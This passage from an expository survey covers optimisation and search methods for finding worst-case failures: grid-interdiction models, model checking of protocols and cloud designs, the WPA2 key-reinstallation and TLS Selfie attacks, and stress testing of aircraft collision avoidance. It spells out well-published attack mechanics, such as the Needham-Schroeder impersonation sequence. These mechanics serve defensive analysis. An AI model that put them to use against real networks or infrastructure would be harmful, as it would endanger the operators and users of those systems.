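At the largest budget, the heuristic underestimated the worst case by 876 MW, about a fifth, and the error was not apparent from its output. When Red's objective was instead the total energy lost before repairs were complete, the heuristic came within 3% of the exact answer in all three tests.

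The exact method took up to three minutes on the 48-bus grid, but for a grid with thousands of buses the computer ran out of memory while setting up the problem. Decomposition scales better. In 2009 Salmeron and colleagues ran it for up to an hour on a test system with more than 5,000 buses. It reached a gap of 1% whenever the objective was total energy lost, but when the objective was load lost at peak demand, the gap averaged 6.5% and reached 10.9%.

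These gaps depend on an assumption in step 2, that losing a component reduces the power delivered by no more than the power it carries and that restoring one never makes things worse. Neither part is always true. Suppose two lines with the same electrical properties join two buses, one with a capacity of 100 MW and the other 10 MW. The larger line alone can deliver 100 MW. With both in service, the power splits equally between them, so the smaller line limits the total to 20 MW. Salmeron and colleagues gave this counterexample, but they also reported thousands of rounds in which no attack exceeded its computed upper bound, and felt "secure" in relying on the assumption. The large-grid gaps therefore have good experimental support but are not mathematically proven.

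Choosing what to harden adds an outer loop. The program picks the best defence against the attacks it has found so far, finds the most damaging attack on that defence, adds that attack to the set and picks again. In 2006 Brown and colleagues could solve this three-stage problem only for a grid of modest size.

### Results on the test grids

The smaller of the two grids has a demand of 2,850 MW. Salmeron and colleagues found that an attacker with six units of attack resources could cut off 1,373 MW, or 48% of the load, by attacking six lines. A second attack, on a substation and three lines, cut off 1,258 MW. The first attack causes the larger immediate loss, but the second could take much longer to repair, because the researchers assumed a repair time of 72 hours for a line and 768 hours (32 days) for a destroyed transformer or large substation.

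They then changed the objective to energy lost until repair. The program chose a substation, a transformer and a single line. This attack cut off only 902 MW at first, but customers lost 557,712 MWh in all, more than five times as much as in the attack on six lines. An owner who measured only the first hour would have protected the wrong equipment, even if the optimality gap had been small. When the researchers treated the two substations in this plan as invulnerable, the worst attack the heuristic could find caused a loss of 272,160 MWh, about half as much.

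Brown and colleagues tested the full three-stage model on the 48-bus grid, where Red could attack four lines and Blue could harden eight. They also programmed a rule of thumb that a planner might follow, which was to protect every line in the worst attack and then use the remaining hardening as well as possible. Unserved energy cost $1,000 per megawatt-hour in the model, so a cost of $915,023 an hour means a loss of about 915 MW.

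| Lines hardened | Cost of the worst remaining attack, per hour |
|---|---|
| None | $915,023 |
| The four lines in the worst attack, plus the best four others | $538,192 |
| The best eight | $421,028 |

The rule of thumb left a worst case 28% more costly than the best defence did. The best defence covered only two of the four lines in the original worst attack. Once those two were protected, Red's best option was to attack targets outside the original four.

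Military planners compile ranked lists of "defended assets", which work only if the best set of five assets to protect is the best set of four plus one more. Brown and colleagues concluded that the two sets may have nothing in common. They compared this to placing bomb-disposal trucks, since a town with one truck would station it in the centre, but a town with two would choose two quite different sites. Tönges, Härtel and Braun (2025), in *Vulnerability-Based Optimal Grid Defense Strategies for Enhancing Cyber-Physical Energy System Resilience*, found the same effect on a 30-bus test grid, where the best single component to protect could be absent from the best larger set. Ranked lists are still common enough that a textbook chapter, *Operational Energy Vulnerability and Resilience* (Eisenberg and Alderson, 2024), marks the practice of listing assets and prioritising them "not recommended".

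Brown and colleagues were also wary of expert judgement. They wanted civilian planners to prepare for what an attacker could do and rely less on subjective estimates of what an attacker is likely to do. Their evidence includes about 70 case studies in which "red teams" of military officer-students gathered public data on an infrastructure system and built a model of it with the researchers' help. The modelled damage was sometimes greater and sometimes less than the researchers had predicted, and the best attacks did not always hit the obvious components.

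These case studies support using the software, but they can't show that it outperforms a human red team, because the officers worked with the program rather than against it. The 28% figure has the same limitation as ART's 27%, because the researchers wrote the rule it is measured against.

### Equations, loads and budgets

An optimality gap of zero proves that no attack is worse under the model's equations, but other equations can rank attacks differently. The DC model leaves out voltage limits and reactive power, the part of an alternating current that supports voltage without doing useful work. Tönges, Braun and Härtel (2025), in *Vulnerability Analysis Evaluating Bilevel Optimal Power Flow Approaches for Multiple Load Cases*, compared it with a more detailed AC model on an 82-bus test grid. For each of 16 moments, they looked for the AC model's five worst two-line attacks in a list of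 at least 50 attacks from the DC model. The lists lacked 15.6% of them. The AC model is also a simplification, so this figure reflects disagreement between two approximations and is not an error rate for real grids.

The worst attack also changes with the load. Tönges, Braun and Härtel examined 1,344 moments across two weeks of the year and found an attack whose average loss was more than 77% of the largest average, but which analysts would often miss if they did not compare results across time. Planners can account for this with the method from the 30-bus study, which first lists several hundred damaging attacks, then takes about a second to choose the components whose protection blocks the worst of them. Planners can combine lists from different hours and try different defence budgets without solving the whole three-stage problem again.

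Cho, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Neural Approximations for Bilevel Adversarial Problems in Power Grids*, kept more of the AC physics and trained a neural network to predict the smallest loss the operator could achieve after each attack. On test grids of 14 and 118 buses, their method took under a minute and its results were within 5.8%, on average, of those from conventional methods. This "optimality gap" is an average distance from known answers, so it doesn't bound the loss in a new case. The method also excludes attacks that split the grid into disconnected islands. In the invented grid, the only harmful attacks are cutting V, which isolates the village, and cutting P and Q together, which isolates the town, and the method would exclude both.

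People also have to choose the attack budget. Brown and colleagues suggest setting it at a level that few people would think too low, and Salmeron and colleagues recommend solving the problem for a range of budgets. A plain limit on the number of targets can allow attacks that no real group could coordinate, such as attacks on components hundreds of miles apart. *Credible Interdiction for Transmission Systems* (2019) restricts Red by geography or by position in the network and compares the results with those from a plain limit.

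### Cascades and operators who make mistakes

When a line fails, its power shifts to other lines. If one of them overloads, automatic relays may disconnect it, which overloads the next. Salmeron and colleagues left these cascading failures out of the model and measured the loss after the operator had restored all undamaged equipment. They defended this choice in 2009 by arguing that operators can recover from a cascade within hours or days, while replacing a transformer can take weeks or months.

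Their figures support this when the objective is total energy. A day-long blackout of the entire 2,850 MW grid would leave 68,400 MWh undelivered, about an eighth of the loss from the worst long-term attack. The argument is much weaker for the first few hours, when a total blackout would cut off twice as much load as the worst six-person attack in the model. It also does not cover small attacks that appear harmless in the model. In the invented grid, cutting P sheds no load because Q takes over. If a faulty relay then disconnects Q, a single cut blacks out the town, although the model's worst case for one cut was 10 MW.

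Baldick later worked on adding cascades. In *Interdiction Analysis of Electric Grids Combining Cascading Outage and Medium-Term Impacts*, Wang and Baldick (2014) simulate the cascade first and then calculate the longer-term loss. They search for attacks with a heuristic, so the wider model lacks the earlier guarantee. Cascades also undermine the reasoning behind the ceilings. *Cascading Events in the Aftermath of a Targeted Physical Attack* reports that attacking more targets sometimes did less damage, and that losing certain lines partway through a cascade could prevent the grid from collapsing.

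Operator error is a problem even without a cascade. The inner minimum assumes that the operator finds and carries out the best possible response. The "worst case" therefore combines the worst attack with the best recovery, and losses under a tired or misinformed operator could exceed the upper bound. None of these models includes such an operator, but a planner could roughly estimate the effect by rerunning the calculation with certain responses forbidden or delayed.

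Brown and colleagues' model also assumes that a hardened component never fails, but a wall around a substation does not stop an employee from opening a switch. Suppose Blue has hardened P, and one of Red's two cuts comes from an insider who can disable any line. The insider opens P, an accomplice cuts Q, and the town loses its 60 MW. Hardening Q or V instead would not help. Like the bribe in the warehouse example, this attack exploits a flaw outside the model. The model also omits how an outsider would get through the fence, which analysts of nuclear plants model separately.

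### Attackers who know too much or do something else

The models also assume that Red knows the grid perfectly and predicts the operator's response. Brown and colleagues call this assumption strong but prudent, because an attacker who knows less can do no more damage than one who knows everything. If Red makes mistakes, the computed loss is still a valid upper limit and so safe for Blue to use, but it is too low if the operator makes mistakes.

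The assumption can still lead Blue to spend money in the wrong place. Someone who can make two cuts but does not know the grid might attack V because it is easy to see. Hardening P would still limit the loss to 10 MW, but hardening V would have prevented it altogether. To choose between the two, Blue would need to estimate how likely each kind of attacker is. In 2009 Salmeron and colleagues declined to guess at attackers' motives, arguing that a wrong guess could lead planners to overlook a devastating attack.

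The 2004 models cover only physical attacks and assume that the grid's control systems are already secure. Recent models include other kinds of attack. In the 30-bus study, Red can disconnect remotely controlled generators as well as cut lines. *Defending the power grid by segmenting the EV charging cyber infrastructure* (2026) considers an attacker who takes over electric-vehicle chargers and changes their demand to disturb the grid. Blue decides how to divide the chargers among separate network segments, and the model then finds the worst attack an "omniscient adversary" could make on that design. Such an attack can cause harm without any line failing, so a model limited to cutting lines would miss it even with an optimality gap of zero.

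Researchers at the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) are trying to search a wider range of moves. According to PNNL, experts currently write attack sequences for grids and similar systems by hand, which is slow and expensive, and too few people have the skills to do it. Its project uses a detailed emulator and reinforcement learning, in which a program improves through trial and error, to build attacks that combine several computer and physical steps, and experts can guide the learning. This approach can include moves that are hard to write as linear equations, but it gives no upper bound on the attacks it has yet to find.

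## Exhaustive search of protocol and cloud-system designs

The grid programs can prove a limit on the damage because they use linear equations. Linear equations can't describe a login procedure or a data store, but a designer can often reduce one to a finite number of possible situations. A program can then check every situation, much as the warehouse program tried all 1,440 break-ins. Computer scientists call this model checking, and it lets a designer attack a design before anyone has written the code.

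### How a model checker works

A *state* describes everything in the model at one moment. A *transition* is a single step from one state to another, such as a message arriving or a disk failing. The designer writes down the starting state, the permitted transitions and a *property* that must always hold. The checker takes every permitted transition from the starting state, records each new state, and repeats this from those states until no new ones appear. If the property fails anywhere, the checker returns the steps that led there, called a *trace*. A checker that explores states in order of their number of steps from the start finds a shortest trace first.

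Suppose a data store keeps a file on two disks and must never lose both copies. When a disk fails, the software puts a blank replacement into service and then copies the file onto it. The designer assumes that neither disk will fail while the other is out of service.

| Steps from the start | New states | Does a copy survive? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Both disks hold the file | Yes |
| 1 | One disk has failed and the other holds the file | Yes |
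| 2 | A blank replacement is in service and the other disk holds the file | Yes |
| 3 | The replacement is still blank and the other disk has failed | No |

Ordinary tests could easily miss this fault, because the second failure has to come in the short gap before the software makes the copy. The checker tries that failure however unlikely it is. The fix is to copy the file before putting the disk into service. With that change, the checker explores every reachable state without finding a loss, which proves that the design is safe in this model. A power surge could still destroy both disks at once, but the designer excluded that case from the model.

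"Never lose both copies" is a *safety* property, which a single bad state can violate. A *liveness* property requires something to happen eventually, such as the store returning to two full copies. The faulty design violates that too, because the replacement could fail repeatedly before the copy is complete, which appears in the trace as an endless loop.

The number of states grows very quickly with the size of the system. Each disk in the example can hold the file, be blank or be out of service, so 20 disks have up to 3²⁰ combinations, or about 3.5 billion. Designers therefore leave out detail and check small versions of the system, and they need some other reason to believe that the results apply to the full-size one.

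### An attacker who controls the network

Two computers that want to prove their identities to each other follow a protocol, a fixed sequence of messages. In a model of a protocol, many of the transitions belong to an attacker. The usual choice is the Dolev-Yao attacker, who controls the whole network but cannot break encryption. Lowe, in *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR*, gave this intruder four powers:

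- to overhear or block any message
- to decrypt messages that somebody has encrypted with the intruder's own public key
- to build new messages from what the intruder knows
- to replay an encrypted message without understanding it

The intruder is also an ordinary user of the network, so honest users may start conversations with it.

A few rules define which messages the intruder can build. Let *S* be everything the intruder knew at the start or has seen since, and let *S* ⊢ *m* mean that the intruder can produce message *m* from *S*. Let {*m*}ₖ be *m* encrypted with key *k*, and let *k*⁻¹ be the key that decrypts it.

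- If *m* is in *S*, then *S* ⊢ *m*.
- If *S* ⊢ *m* and *S* ⊢ *n*, then the intruder can join the two, and it can also split a joined message into its parts.
- If *S* ⊢ *m* and *S* ⊢ *k*, then *S* ⊢ {*m*}ₖ.
- If *S* ⊢ {*m*}ₖ and *S* ⊢ *k*⁻¹, then *S* ⊢ *m*.

The last rule is the only way to open an encrypted message, so no move breaks the encryption. Paulson (2022), in *Verifying cryptographic protocols, I*, explains that no protocol could be secure if the encryption were weak, and that researchers use these models to look for attacks that bypass the encryption.

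### Seventeen years of a broken protocol

Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published their public-key protocol in 1978. Each user has a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message to that user, and a secret key that decrypts it. Four of the protocol's seven messages only fetch public keys from a server. Lowe assumed everyone already had the keys and studied the other three messages. *Na* and *Nb* are nonces, random numbers that Alice and Bob each create for a single run of the protocol.

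| Message | From | To | Contents | Encrypted for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice | Bob | *Na*, "Alice" | Bob |
| 2 | Bob | Alice | *Na*, *Nb* | Alice |
| 3 | Alice | Bob | *Nb* | Bob |

Only Bob can open message 1, so when *Na* comes back, Alice concludes that she is talking to Bob. Bob concludes that he is talking to Alice when *Nb* comes back, because only she can open message 2. In 1989 Burrows, Abadi and Needham published a proof of the protocol, but Lowe calls their proof incorrect.

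*An attack on the Needham-Schroeder public-key authentication protocol* (Lowe, 1995) showed how an intruder can run two conversations at once and pass as Alice, so that Bob wrongly concludes he is talking to her.

| Step | From | To | Contents | Encrypted for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice | Intruder | *Na*, "Alice" | Intruder |
| 2 | Intruder, posing as Alice | Bob | *Na*, "Alice" | Bob |
| 3 | Bob | Alice, but the intruder intercepts it | *Na*, *Nb* | Alice |
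| 4 | Intruder | Alice | *Na*, *Nb* (the same message, unopened) | Alice |
| 5 | Alice | Intruder | *Nb* | Intruder |
| 6 | Intruder, posing as Alice | Bob | *Nb* | Bob |

The attack begins when Alice starts an ordinary conversation with the intruder. The intruder decrypts her message, re-encrypts it for Bob and sends it on. Bob's reply is encrypted for Alice, so the intruder cannot read it and forwards it to her. She finds her own nonce inside, as she expects, and sends back the other nonce, *Nb*, encrypted for the intruder. The intruder can now finish the run with Bob. If Bob is a bank, the intruder can use the two nonces to send a convincing request to transfer £1,000 out of Alice's account.

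This attack works because the intruder is a user whom Alice might contact. It doesn't require breaking any encryption, and Alice and Bob both follow the protocol exactly. Even an exhaustive search would not have found it if the model had assumed that the attacker was an outsider with no key.

Lowe repaired the protocol by adding Bob's name to message 2. When the intruder forwards the message in step 4, Alice sees "Bob" where she expects the intruder's name, and stops.

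### What Lowe did and what the program did

The 1995 paper describes the attack and the repair without mentioning a tool, and only conjectures that the repaired protocol is safe. The follow-up paper shows how the model checker FDR finds the attack. LSV, a French computer science laboratory that kept a library of protocols, credits FDR with the original discovery, but the 1995 paper does not confirm this.

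In the follow-up paper, Lowe wrote the models of Alice, Bob and the intruder by hand, in a notation for programs that exchange messages. He also wrote the two properties for FDR to check: that Alice commits to a session with Bob only if Bob has taken part, and the same with the roles reversed. FDR confirmed the first property and found a sequence of eight events that violated the second. Lowe translated these events into the six messages above. He then designed the repair, and FDR found no attack on the repaired protocol. Checks like these typically took less than two minutes.

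But the search covered only one run by Alice and one by Bob. An intruder might learn something useful from a thousand runs among many users, and no finite number of larger searches could rule that out. Lowe instead proved by hand that any attack on a larger system would also appear in the small one.

Lowe noted that, even without FDR, reasoning about the repaired protocol rules out an attack in which the intruder impersonates Alice to Bob. To pass as Alice, the intruder has to return Bob's nonce, which Bob sends only in a message that Alice alone can decrypt. The repaired message names Bob, so Alice will respond only if she is already trying to talk to him. In that case she really is taking part, and the intruder has not deceived Bob about her.

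A person and a program together therefore produced the guarantee, which still depends on the rules for encryption. Lowe warned that the proof does not hold for cipher block chaining, a way of encrypting long messages that can let an attacker split one encrypted message into several usable pieces.

### Amazon's cloud designs

In a cloud service, accidents usually take the place of an attacker. Machines crash, messages arrive late, and an operator restarts something at the wrong moment. *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (Newcombe et al., 2015) describes how engineers at Amazon's cloud-computing business began in 2011 to model such events in TLA+, a mathematical language for describing systems. A checker called TLC then searches the possible sequences of events.

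"How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods" argues that people are bad at judging which combinations of events are too rare to matter. Amazon's storage service S3 was handling 1.1 million requests a second by 2013. At that rate, something that goes wrong once in a billion requests happens about every 15 minutes.

Their best-documented case is DynamoDB, a database that keeps copies of customers' data in several data centres. Its designer had already tested the code on a simulated network that lost, duplicated and reordered messages, and had written informal proofs that exposed several bugs in early versions. Engineers had also run long stress tests on real hardware. The designer then learned TLA+ and wrote a detailed model in a couple of weeks. TLC checked the model on ten machines with eight cores each.

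The search found a fault that could lose data if certain failures and recovery steps overlapped with other work. Triggering it took at least 35 steps, but Newcombe and colleagues report that Amazon's engineers have often seen combinations of events at least as complicated in practice. The fault had passed design reviews, code reviews and testing, and the designer was convinced that more reviewing and testing would not have found it.

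Another case comes close to a direct comparison between human reviewers and automated search. An algorithm contained a subtle bug that several reviews had missed and that was found only after months of testing. An engineer new to TLA+ spent two weeks learning it and writing a model, and TLC then found the bug in seconds. This comparison favors TLC, because the engineer knew there was a bug and could make sure the model included the relevant details. TLC's result on the fix is more convincing, because the team had already designed and reviewed that fix when TLC showed that the problem could still occur by a different route. A second, stronger fix passed the check.

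Newcombe and colleagues describe one kind of failure that they could not model. If a server slows down briefly, its clients may give up waiting and resend their requests. The extra requests slow the server further, which causes more retries. The service becomes useless although every component follows its design, so there may be no forbidden state for TLC to find. They do not list the faults that reviewers caught and TLC could not.

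They also admit that they do not know whether the finished code matches the design that TLC checked.

### Amazon's practice ten years later

Amazon has since worked on both problems. Amazon Web Services (2023) reported more than 100 TLA+ models in its code repositories, but many engineers had found the language hard to learn. *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS* (Brooker and Desai, 2025) describes a second language, P, in which programmers model a system as a set of machines that exchange messages. The S3 team used P when it changed the service so that customers always read the latest version of a file. The models exposed several design faults early in that work.

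In 2023, Amazon built PObserve, which checks whether the events logged by a running system are ones that the P model allows. This can reveal a mismatch between code and design, but only in behaviour that has occurred, so it lacks the exhaustive coverage of the original search.

Brooker and Desai call the retry problem a *metastable failure*, in which the system stays broken after the trigger is gone until somebody intervenes, for example by cutting the load sharply. They rank it among the most important causes of cloud outages. Amazon's engineers increasingly study it by simulating the system's behaviour over time, sometimes using the same TLA+ and P models. Brooker and Desai describe the tools as early-stage and the modelling as resource-intensive.

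Brooker and Desai also expected language models to start helping developers write formal models soon, as they already helped with software tests. This could save time, since Amazon's engineers typically needed two or three weeks to learn TLA+ well enough to get useful results. If formal models took less effort to write, developers could also write several for one design and compare them. Two Amazon engineers had done this by hand, modelling the same algorithm independently and in quite different styles, and both found the same critical bug. However, models that share an omission would still miss the same attack, and both of the best-known failures of protocol proofs began with an omission.

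### The Wi-Fi key that a phone installs twice

The WPA2 protocol protects most Wi-Fi connections. In 2005 Changhua He and colleagues published a proof that its handshake, the opening exchange between a device and a router, was secure. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed that an attacker could defeat WPA2 without guessing the password.

In the handshake, a phone and a router exchange random numbers and combine them with a secret based on the password to calculate a session key. The router then sends message 3. After receiving it, the phone *installs* the key, meaning it starts using the key, and confirms with message 4. Installing the key also sets a packet counter to zero. The phone encrypts each packet with the key and the current counter value, then raises the counter by one.

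The attacker sits between the phone and the router and blocks message 4. When the router doesn't receive it, it resends message 3 in case that message was lost. The phone then installs the same key a second time and resets the counter to zero, so it may reuse counter values from packets it has already sent.

The key and the counter together generate a stream of bits *s*, which the phone combines with each message by the exclusive-or operation, written ⊕. If two messages *m*₁ and *m*₂ use the same stream, the attacker sees *c*₁ = *m*₁ ⊕ *s* and *c*₂ = *m*₂ ⊕ *s*. The stream cancels out:

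*c*₁ ⊕ *c*₂ = *m*₁ ⊕ *m*₂

An attacker who knows or can guess the first message can now read the second. The attacker never learns the session key, so a proof that the key stays secret would not rule out this attack.

The proof did not account for the fact that a device may install the same key more than once and reset the counter each time. *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* (Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger, 2020) found three simplifications in the 2005 work, any one of which was enough to hide the attack. That work did not model the properties of the encryption that follows the handshake, tracked only one of the counters and assumed it always rises, and treated the handshake as a linear sequence of messages, without the repeats that reset a counter.

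The missing part was how the honest phone reacts to a repeated message. Modeling a more powerful attacker would not have helped, because the usual network attacker can already block a message.

People found the WPA2 flaw by looking at code and asking what happens if a program calls the key-setting function a second time. Vanhoef (2017), in *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, recalls being asked at a PhD defence in 2016 whether WPA2 was really secure. It seemed to be, given the proof and 14 years in which only password guessing had succeeded as an attack.

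Later models include the missing step. The first repairs were based on informal arguments, and in 2018 Vanhoef and Piessens found variants of the attack that bypassed both their own countermeasures and the one in the official standard. Cremers and colleagues then built a model with repeated messages, counters, sleep mode and an attacker who can exploit a reused counter value. They checked it with Tamarin, a program that works backwards from a supposed violation through every way it could have happened. The search can cover any number of runs of the protocol, but it may never finish without human guidance.

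The model reproduces the attacks when the repairs are left out. Tamarin proved that two of the repairs together keep the keys secret and ensure that the two sides authenticate each other. One repair stops a device from resetting the counter of a key it is already using, and the other makes it delete the shared group key before sleeping. Most of the proofs ran automatically, taking about two hours in total, but three needed manual guidance. *Modelling of 802.11 4-Way handshake attacks and analysis of security properties* describes another Tamarin model that covers key reinstallation.

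Cremers and colleagues found no further attacks on the design. This is much better evidence of its security than the 2005 proof, because their model can at least reproduce the known attacks. They found no way to make a repaired device reinstall a group key, but they did not prove it impossible. Their model also does not cover faulty equipment. In the Kr00k vulnerability, for example, some Wi-Fi chips kept sending data after the device had disconnected.

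### A computer that authenticates itself

TLS 1.3, the current version of the protocol that secures web connections, received far more scrutiny than WPA2. Researchers wrote security proofs while engineers were still designing it. Even so, *Selfie* (Drucker and Gueron, 2019) described an attack on one of its options the year after the protocol's release.

With this option, two computers prove their identities with a secret key they already share, called a pre-shared key. Suppose Alice's and Bob's computers share a key, and each can act as a client, which opens connections, or a server, which answers them. Alice's client sends an opening message to Bob. The attacker sends it back to Alice's own server, which has the right key and replies. The attacker returns that reply to her client, and the handshake succeeds. Alice's computer now treats the connection as a connection to Bob, although Bob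 has received nothing.

*Guidance for External Pre-Shared Key (PSK) Usage in TLS* (Housley, Hoyland and colleagues, 2022) states the missing assumption that exactly one client and one server know each key and that they never switch roles. The TLS specification did not enforce this assumption.

Kobeissi (2019), in *Selfie's Reflections on Formal Verification for TLS 1.3*, explains how two sets of models in an earlier verification he co-wrote missed the Selfie attack. One set allowed each key to belong to only one client and one server, so the attack fell outside the model. The other set included the attack but checked a faulty property, which counted a session as correct whether the key authenticated the client to the server or to itself.

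Drucker and Gueron found the problem by analysing the protocol and demonstrated it on OpenSSL, a widely used implementation. They pointed out that reflection attacks, which send a computer's own messages back to it, were already known in other settings. A human reviewer with a checklist of known attacks might therefore have caught this one sooner than another run of the same models would have.

The severity of the attack depends on the application. Kobeissi argues that a client expecting a server will normally receive nonsense from itself, and the session will fail. He adds that the earlier proofs focused on much more damaging attacks and came with stated limits. This defence is fair for ordinary web browsing but weaker for networks in which every computer acts as both client and server, the case Drucker and Gueron had in mind. For instance, if Alice's computer asks Bob's to store a backup,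 her own server might accept the file and report success, leaving her without a second copy.

Housley and colleagues also describe a broader version with three computers that share a key. The attacker redirects Alice's message from Bob to Carol, and Alice completes the handshake with Carol, believing she has reached Bob. If Carol's computer accepts weaker encryption than Bob's, the attacker might also be able to force the connection to use it.

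Later models have begun to cover these cases. Drucker and Gueron extended the model to include the missing assumption, which changed its security claims. *On post-handshake authentication and external PSKs in TLS 1.3* examines keys that more than two computers may hold, and finds a further vulnerability when a connection relies only on such a key.

Engineers can also try to make the old assumption true. Housley and colleagues recommend limiting each key to one client and one server, or adding both identities to the exchange, which is close to Lowe's 1995 repair. But they note that all the devices in some fleets of small devices may share a single key, and Kobeissi doubted that anyone could enforce a ban on sharing.

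## Searching for the likeliest failure of an aircraft collision-avoidance design

A model checker reports any forbidden state it can reach, however improbable the route. This is useful for checking a login protocol, because an attacker can create rare situations on purpose. It is less useful for a system that warns airline pilots of collisions, because any design can fail if, for example, a pilot suddenly dives at a nearby aircraft. Engineers need to know which failures are likely enough to be worth fixing.

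Large passenger and cargo aircraft must carry a collision-avoidance system. The current one, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), has been in operation since 1993. It tracks nearby aircraft by radio and, some 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision, tells the pilot to climb, descend or hold a certain vertical speed, an instruction called a resolution advisory. In the 2010s the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was developing a replacement, ACAS X, and gave prototypes to researchers, who searched them for failures.

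### Why random simulation finds so little

Engineers usually test these systems on large numbers of random encounters and count the near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. For such tests, researchers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory used radar records of US airspace to build a statistical model of how pilots turn, climb and change speed from one moment to the next.

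In one set of almost six million simulated encounters, the probability of a near collision with ACAS X was about one in 5,700. Random simulation is a sound way to estimate such a rate, but it is slow to reveal how the failures happen. It is even slower at showing whether one particular starting position can lead to a failure. Suppose a failure from that position requires the pilots to make a certain move in each of five successive seconds, and each move has a probability of 0.2. Random simulation will produce that sequence about once in 3,125 runs. If the failure requires ten such moves, it will appear about once in ten million runs.

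Engineers testing TCAS had also tried varying a few parameters of a head-on encounter, but this left out most other encounters. Model checking had worked only on simplified versions of ACAS X.

### A reward for likely failures

*Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2015) proposed a search for the most probable route to a near collision. At each time step, the program chooses the *disturbances*, which are the things the simulation would otherwise leave to chance. These could include wind, sensor errors or the behaviour of pilots.

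In the ACAS X tests, the program controlled only how the pilots flew when they were not following an advisory. The simulated sensors made no random errors, and every pilot obeyed advisories perfectly after a fixed delay of five seconds for the first instruction and three for any change to it. The search therefore could not find a failure that depended on a noisy sensor reading or a slow pilot. In *Modelling and Simulation of Intrinsic Uncertainties in Validation of Collision Avoidance Systems*, Stroeve, Blom and colleagues treat both kinds of variation as intrinsic to how these systems perform.

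The program earns a reward at each step and tries to make the total as high as possible. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, give the reward in this form:

- log *p*(*x* | *s*) for each step before the end, where *p*(*x* | *s*) is the probability of disturbance *x* in situation *s*
- *R*ₑ, a fixed bonus, if the encounter ends in a near collision
- −*d* if it ends without one, where *d* is the distance between the aircraft at their closest

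Two five-step paths might both end in a near collision, one through five fairly unusual moves and the other through two very rare moves and three ordinary ones.

| Path | Probability of each step | Probability of the whole path | Sum of the logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.00032 | −8.05 |
| Second | 0.01, 0.01, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.000073 | −9.53 |

Both paths earn the same bonus, so their totals differ only in the logarithms of the probabilities. The first path has the higher total and is about 4.4 times as probable. For paths with the same bonus, ranking by total always matches ranking by probability, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. A program that added the raw probabilities would get 1.0 for the first path and 2.72 for the second, and would wrongly pick the second.

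Lee and Kochenderfer's team first gave an infinite penalty to every path that ended safely, so a pass at 600 feet scored the same as a pass at five miles. Until the program happened upon a near collision, it was doing little more than random sampling. The team later replaced the penalty with the last part of the reward, which subtracts the distance between the aircraft, so that closer passes score higher. Distance is an imperfect guide, since two aircraft 450 feet apart at the same altitude count as a near collision and two aircraft 150 feet apart vertically do not. But it only has to bring the search close enough to earn the bonus, which must be large enough that an unlikely failure still outscores a likely safe flight.

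### How the tree search chooses

The FAA supplied ACAS X as a finished program with its internal workings hidden, so the researchers could not save an encounter halfway through and return to it. Instead, they controlled the random numbers. A computer's random-number generator always produces the same sequence from the same starting number, or *seed*. The search picks one seed for each step, and that seed determines what the pilots do. To return to an earlier situation, the search reruns the encounter from the beginning with the same seeds.

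Monte Carlo tree search, a method known for its success in the board game Go, keeps a branching record of the seeds it has tried. Each round has four stages:

1. The program follows branches already in the tree. In each situation, it takes the seed with the highest value of *Q* + *c*√(ln *N* / *n*). Here *Q* is the average total reward after choosing that seed, *N* is the number of visits to the situation, *n* is the number of times it has tried the seed there, and *c* sets how much it explores.
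2. When it reaches a situation that is not in the tree, it adds it.
3. It plays out the rest of the encounter with random seeds.
4. It adds up the rewards and updates the averages along the path.

Suppose the program has visited a situation 100 times. One seed has averaged −900 over 60 tries, and another has averaged −950 over five. The researchers set *c* to 100, so the second term adds about 28 to the first seed's average and 96 to the second seed's, for totals of −872 and −854. The program tries the second seed next, although the first has done better so far. The extra term shrinks as tries accumulate, so the choice depends increasingly on the averages.

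There are so many possible seeds that a program that kept picking new ones would never gather much information about any of them. The researchers therefore allowed a new seed only while the number already tried in that situation was below 0.5 × *N*^0.85, where *N* is the number of visits to the situation. After 100 visits, this permits about 25 seeds.

Deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns to choose the disturbances, can replace tree search. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reported that it found likelier failures of a self-driving car than tree search did, and did so more efficiently. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Collision Avoidance Systems for Small UASs* applied deep reinforcement learning to a prototype of the ACAS X version for small drones.

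### Near collisions in the ACAS X prototypes

The researchers found near collisions in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters and 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. The encounters began in positions likely to lead to trouble, and the program then steered the pilots towards each other, so these percentages are not failure rates for ACAS X. Tree search found no near collision in the other 82 two-aircraft encounters, but unlike the grid programs, it gives no upper bound to show whether it missed any.

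In a separate test, the researchers gave tree search and random sampling the same computing time on a laptop. Tree search found more near collisions as the time limit rose, while random sampling found none at any limit. This is strong evidence against plain random sampling for this purpose. It is weaker evidence about methods designed for rare events, because the researchers did not test any. One such method is importance sampling, which draws unusual disturbances more often and corrects for this afterwards.

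Most of the failures the search found involved several unlucky events. In one, two aircraft were turning towards each other when ACAS X instructed the higher one to climb. During the pilot's five-second delay, the aircraft crossed in altitude, so the pilot began the climb from below the other aircraft. ACAS X reversed its instruction, but the pilot's delay in responding again left too little time, and the near collision occurred 36 seconds into the encounter. In other cases, pilots manoeuvred sharply in the wrong direction before following the instruction, or accelerated vertically towards an aircraft they were about to pass.

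The probabilities come from the pilot model, and they can be wrong. Real systems warn pilots about nearby traffic before issuing an advisory, which makes sudden manoeuvres towards another aircraft less likely. The simulation omitted these warnings, so it overstated the chance of such manoeuvres. Even a perfect search will rank the wrong failures as most likely if the probability model is wrong.

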